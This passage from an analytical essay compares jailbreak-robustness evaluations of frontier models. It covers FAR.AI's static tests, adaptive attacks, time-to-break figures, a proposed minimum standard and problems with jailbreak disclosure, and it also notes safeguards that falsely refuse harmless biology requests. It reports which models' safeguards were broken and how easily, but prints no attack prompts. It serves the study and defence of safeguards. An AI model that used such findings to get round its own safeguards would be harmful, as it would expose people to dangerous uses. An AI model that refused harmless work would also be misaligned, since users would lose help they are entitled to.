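Still, the zeros are much better evidence than a failed static test usually provides, because the same variants worked hundreds of times on two other leading models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, by contrast, the static test scored 0% even on GPT-5 Mini with no defence. FAR.AI's result shows that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist a large family of common attacks that some competitors don't.

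It doesn't show how they would do against an attacker who learns from each failure. Timm and colleagues left out such attacks because of the cost, although they note that these can be particularly effective against the strongest models. There are several reasons to expect a different result:

- FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but AISI had found one for its cybersecurity safeguards in six hours. OpenAI changed the safeguards in between, so the two tests may not have faced the same system.
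- Franco (2026), in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models*, used automated attacks and concluded that the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model.
- *aiXamine* (2026) gave Gemini 3 a score of 95 out of 100 against one set of fixed jailbreaks but 20 against an adaptive attack. Claude 4.5 scored over 99 and 96. The fixed test put the two models less than 5 points apart, and the adaptive one put them 76 points apart.

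In the last comparison, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B surprisingly scored 99 against the adaptive attack, higher than Claude. It may be very good at refusing, but one kind of adaptive attack isn't enough to show that, and anyone who downloads the model could try to retrain it.

The time an expert needs to break a safeguard may be a better measure of its strength than whether an attack exists. Davies reports that AISI broke every system it tested, but that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. More capable models weren't much harder to break, which suggests that the improvement came from work on the safeguards.

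FAR.AI could also make the tests it has already run more informative by publishing the best success rate that any variant reached on each model. If the best variant reached 70% on either Claude or GPT and only 2% on the other, the table would still show zero universal jailbreaks for both. Companies could add their classifiers' scores to show whether the failed attacks came close to succeeding.

### A minimum standard and newer tests

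Timm and colleagues also propose a minimum standard, which a model meets if no known or easily discovered variant of the listed jailbreaks can reliably make it give practical help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. They recommend layered defences, including monitoring of the model's reasoning and activations, and note that some companies already use the methods needed.

The standard is more useful for identifying weak safeguards than for certifying strong ones. A model that fails is vulnerable to common attacks that other companies have already shown how to stop. A pass means much less, and FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

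Developers will probably train on the listed techniques. That would be worthwhile because attackers use them too, but it would make later passes less informative unless FAR.AI keeps adding new techniques. FAR.AI shared details of the successful attacks with the companies before publication, though it withholds them from the public. Repeating the same test would therefore partly measure how well the companies had patched those attacks.

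The standard also sets no limit on false refusals. This is a practical concern, since FAR.AI tested Fable 5 a few weeks before Anthropic decided that the model's biology safeguards were blocking too much. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an index that gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones. The index's adversarial part uses common techniques, so it has some of the same limits as FAR.AI's test.

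The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, covers newer models. In November, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed about 13% and 44% of the time, respectively. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are good.

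These scores can't be combined into one ranking because the tests define success differently. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a shared scale for rating individual jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. The scale would help companies decide what to fix first, but it could rate only jailbreaks that someone has found and reported.

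Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies, even though companies can usually fix them once they know. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which finds and reports such flaws, so he has direct experience and an interest in better rules. If he and Barton-Cooper are right, even a safeguard that anyone can query may benefit less from outside testing than the table suggests, because some of the people who break it never tell the developer.
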